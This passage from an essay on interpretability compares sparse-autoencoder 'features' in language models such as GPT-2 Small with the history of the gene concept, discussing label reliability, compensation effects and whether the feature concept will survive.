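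Neuronpedia includes a set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small that Joseph Bloom released. In the layer 7 SAE, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled latent 12928 "genes and genetic terms", and GPT-4o mini gave it a similar label. In the layer 1 SAE, latent 21782 has the label "words related to genetics and genes". In the layer 0 SAE, latent 661 responds to people called Gene, according to its labels.

These numbers identify latents only within particular dictionaries. They don't show whether the latents in layers 1 and 7 belong to one feature that persists through the network or to two. If someone retrained the layer 7 SAE from another seed, latent 12928 would probably represent something unrelated, and the latent for genetic terms would have a new number or no counterpart. An entry in a gene database is more durable because it refers to a sequence, so curators can add transcripts to a gene without losing track of which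 gene they mean.

Public dictionaries are still useful because they let researchers examine the same latent, repeat each other's experiments and correct misleading labels without training an SAE. But people can mistake a shared convention for independent agreement. If ten groups study the same published SAE, they will all find the same latents, whether or not another training run would produce them. Similar labels for latent 12928 show only that two language models interpreted it alike.

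Gene databases carry the same risk. A former rule barred listing overlapping genes in bacteria, but biologists could find the omitted genes by returning to the DNA and looking for proteins. Users of a public dictionary can return to the model's activations, but they need a different method, or at least another SAE, to find out what the dictionary has missed.

### Whether the feature will survive

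Biologists still use the concept of the gene decades after it fragmented, so the feature could survive its difficulties too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes a related argument for interpretability as a whole. It points out that living things must have seemed hopelessly complex to the pioneers of molecular biology, genetics and neuroscience, and argues that a comparable effort could make neural networks fully interpretable. The history of these fields shows that early confusion can pass, but it does not guarantee the same outcome for interpretability.

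Before Benzer divided the gene concept, geneticists had used it to predict the results of crosses, and microscopy had supported their maps. They therefore had good reasons to keep the concept when they found that its criteria did not always agree.

Features have a shorter and more mixed record than genes. Researchers have changed a model's answers in predictable ways by moving its activations around the weekday circle, but SAE latents have often done worse than simple probes at detecting known concepts. Gupta and colleagues found the circle again in a related model, although they interpreted it differently, so AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* overstates the problem when it claims that none of the field's findings have "stood the test of time". Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* complains more specifically that different teams reported different results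 when they mapped the same model. It adds that a feature researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

Predicting the result of a new intervention from the results of old ones would be an achievement comparable to the early gene maps. Suppose that removing latent A lowers a model's score for the right answer by 5 points, and removing latent B lowers it by 3. If the effects add up as distances on a map do, removing both should lower it by 8. This prediction could fail because networks sometimes compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which later parts of a network partly made up for attention heads that researchers had switched off, to a degree that varied with the input. If A and B can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing both could lower the score by far more than 8.

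Distances on a gene map don't always add up either, but geneticists could explain the exceptions by double crossovers. Interpretability researchers need a similar account of compensation. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists studied compensation in mice. When researchers briefly silenced a movement-preparing region in one half of the brain, its normal activity soon returned. When they silenced the region in both halves, the activity did not return before the mouse had to move. Each half could evidently restore the other's activity, which the first experiment alone could not have shown.

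Researchers have been training SAEs on language models for only a few years, so it would be unfair to expect features to have the record that genes had by the 1950s. The gene's own record was much thinner in 1909. Because the feature's record is still short, the gene's survival gives us little reason to expect the feature to survive, but the short record isn't evidence that the concept will fail.

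Choosing the gene for the comparison also introduces a selection effect, because we already know that the concept survived. Votsis lists concepts that did not, including phlogiston (a substance that burning things were supposed to release), caloric (a supposed fluid of heat) and the ether (a medium that was supposed to carry light). Astronomers correctly proposed the planet Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet Vulcan, which they proposed to explain an irregularity in the orbit of Mercury, did not exist. Someone who knew only about Neptune would have been too confident about Vulcan. Genetics also has concepts that did not survive, such as Benzer's muton and recon.

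Scientists can abandon a concept and keep some of what they learned using it. Votsis notes that the caloric theory correctly linked heat to the expansion of bodies, and physicists kept this link when they gave up the idea that heat is a fluid. Interpretability researchers could likewise stop using the term "feature" and keep their results about particular directions and subspaces.

A latent is an entry in a file, so researchers can't discover that it doesn't exist, as astronomers did with the supposed planet Vulcan. Votsis makes a similar point about the variables in a dataset, which always measure something but not necessarily what people intended. In the same way, a latent labelled "deception" could actually respond to dialogue in fiction.

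The word "gene" survived, along with several concepts that each suit certain kinds of work, but the single unit that was supposed to meet every criterion did not. If features follow the same course, researchers will have several useful units but no complete list of a model's features that they could search for dangerous ones.

Even a successful concept may not solve the practical problem that made people want it. Tan (2024), in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, compares using mechanistic interpretability for AI safety to curing diseases by understanding every human gene. He points out that this has worked for many diseases, but others still have no effective treatment. He prefers research that starts from how models behave, which he likens to testing treatments to see what helps. People practised inoculation, for example, long before Robert Koch developed germ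 theory.
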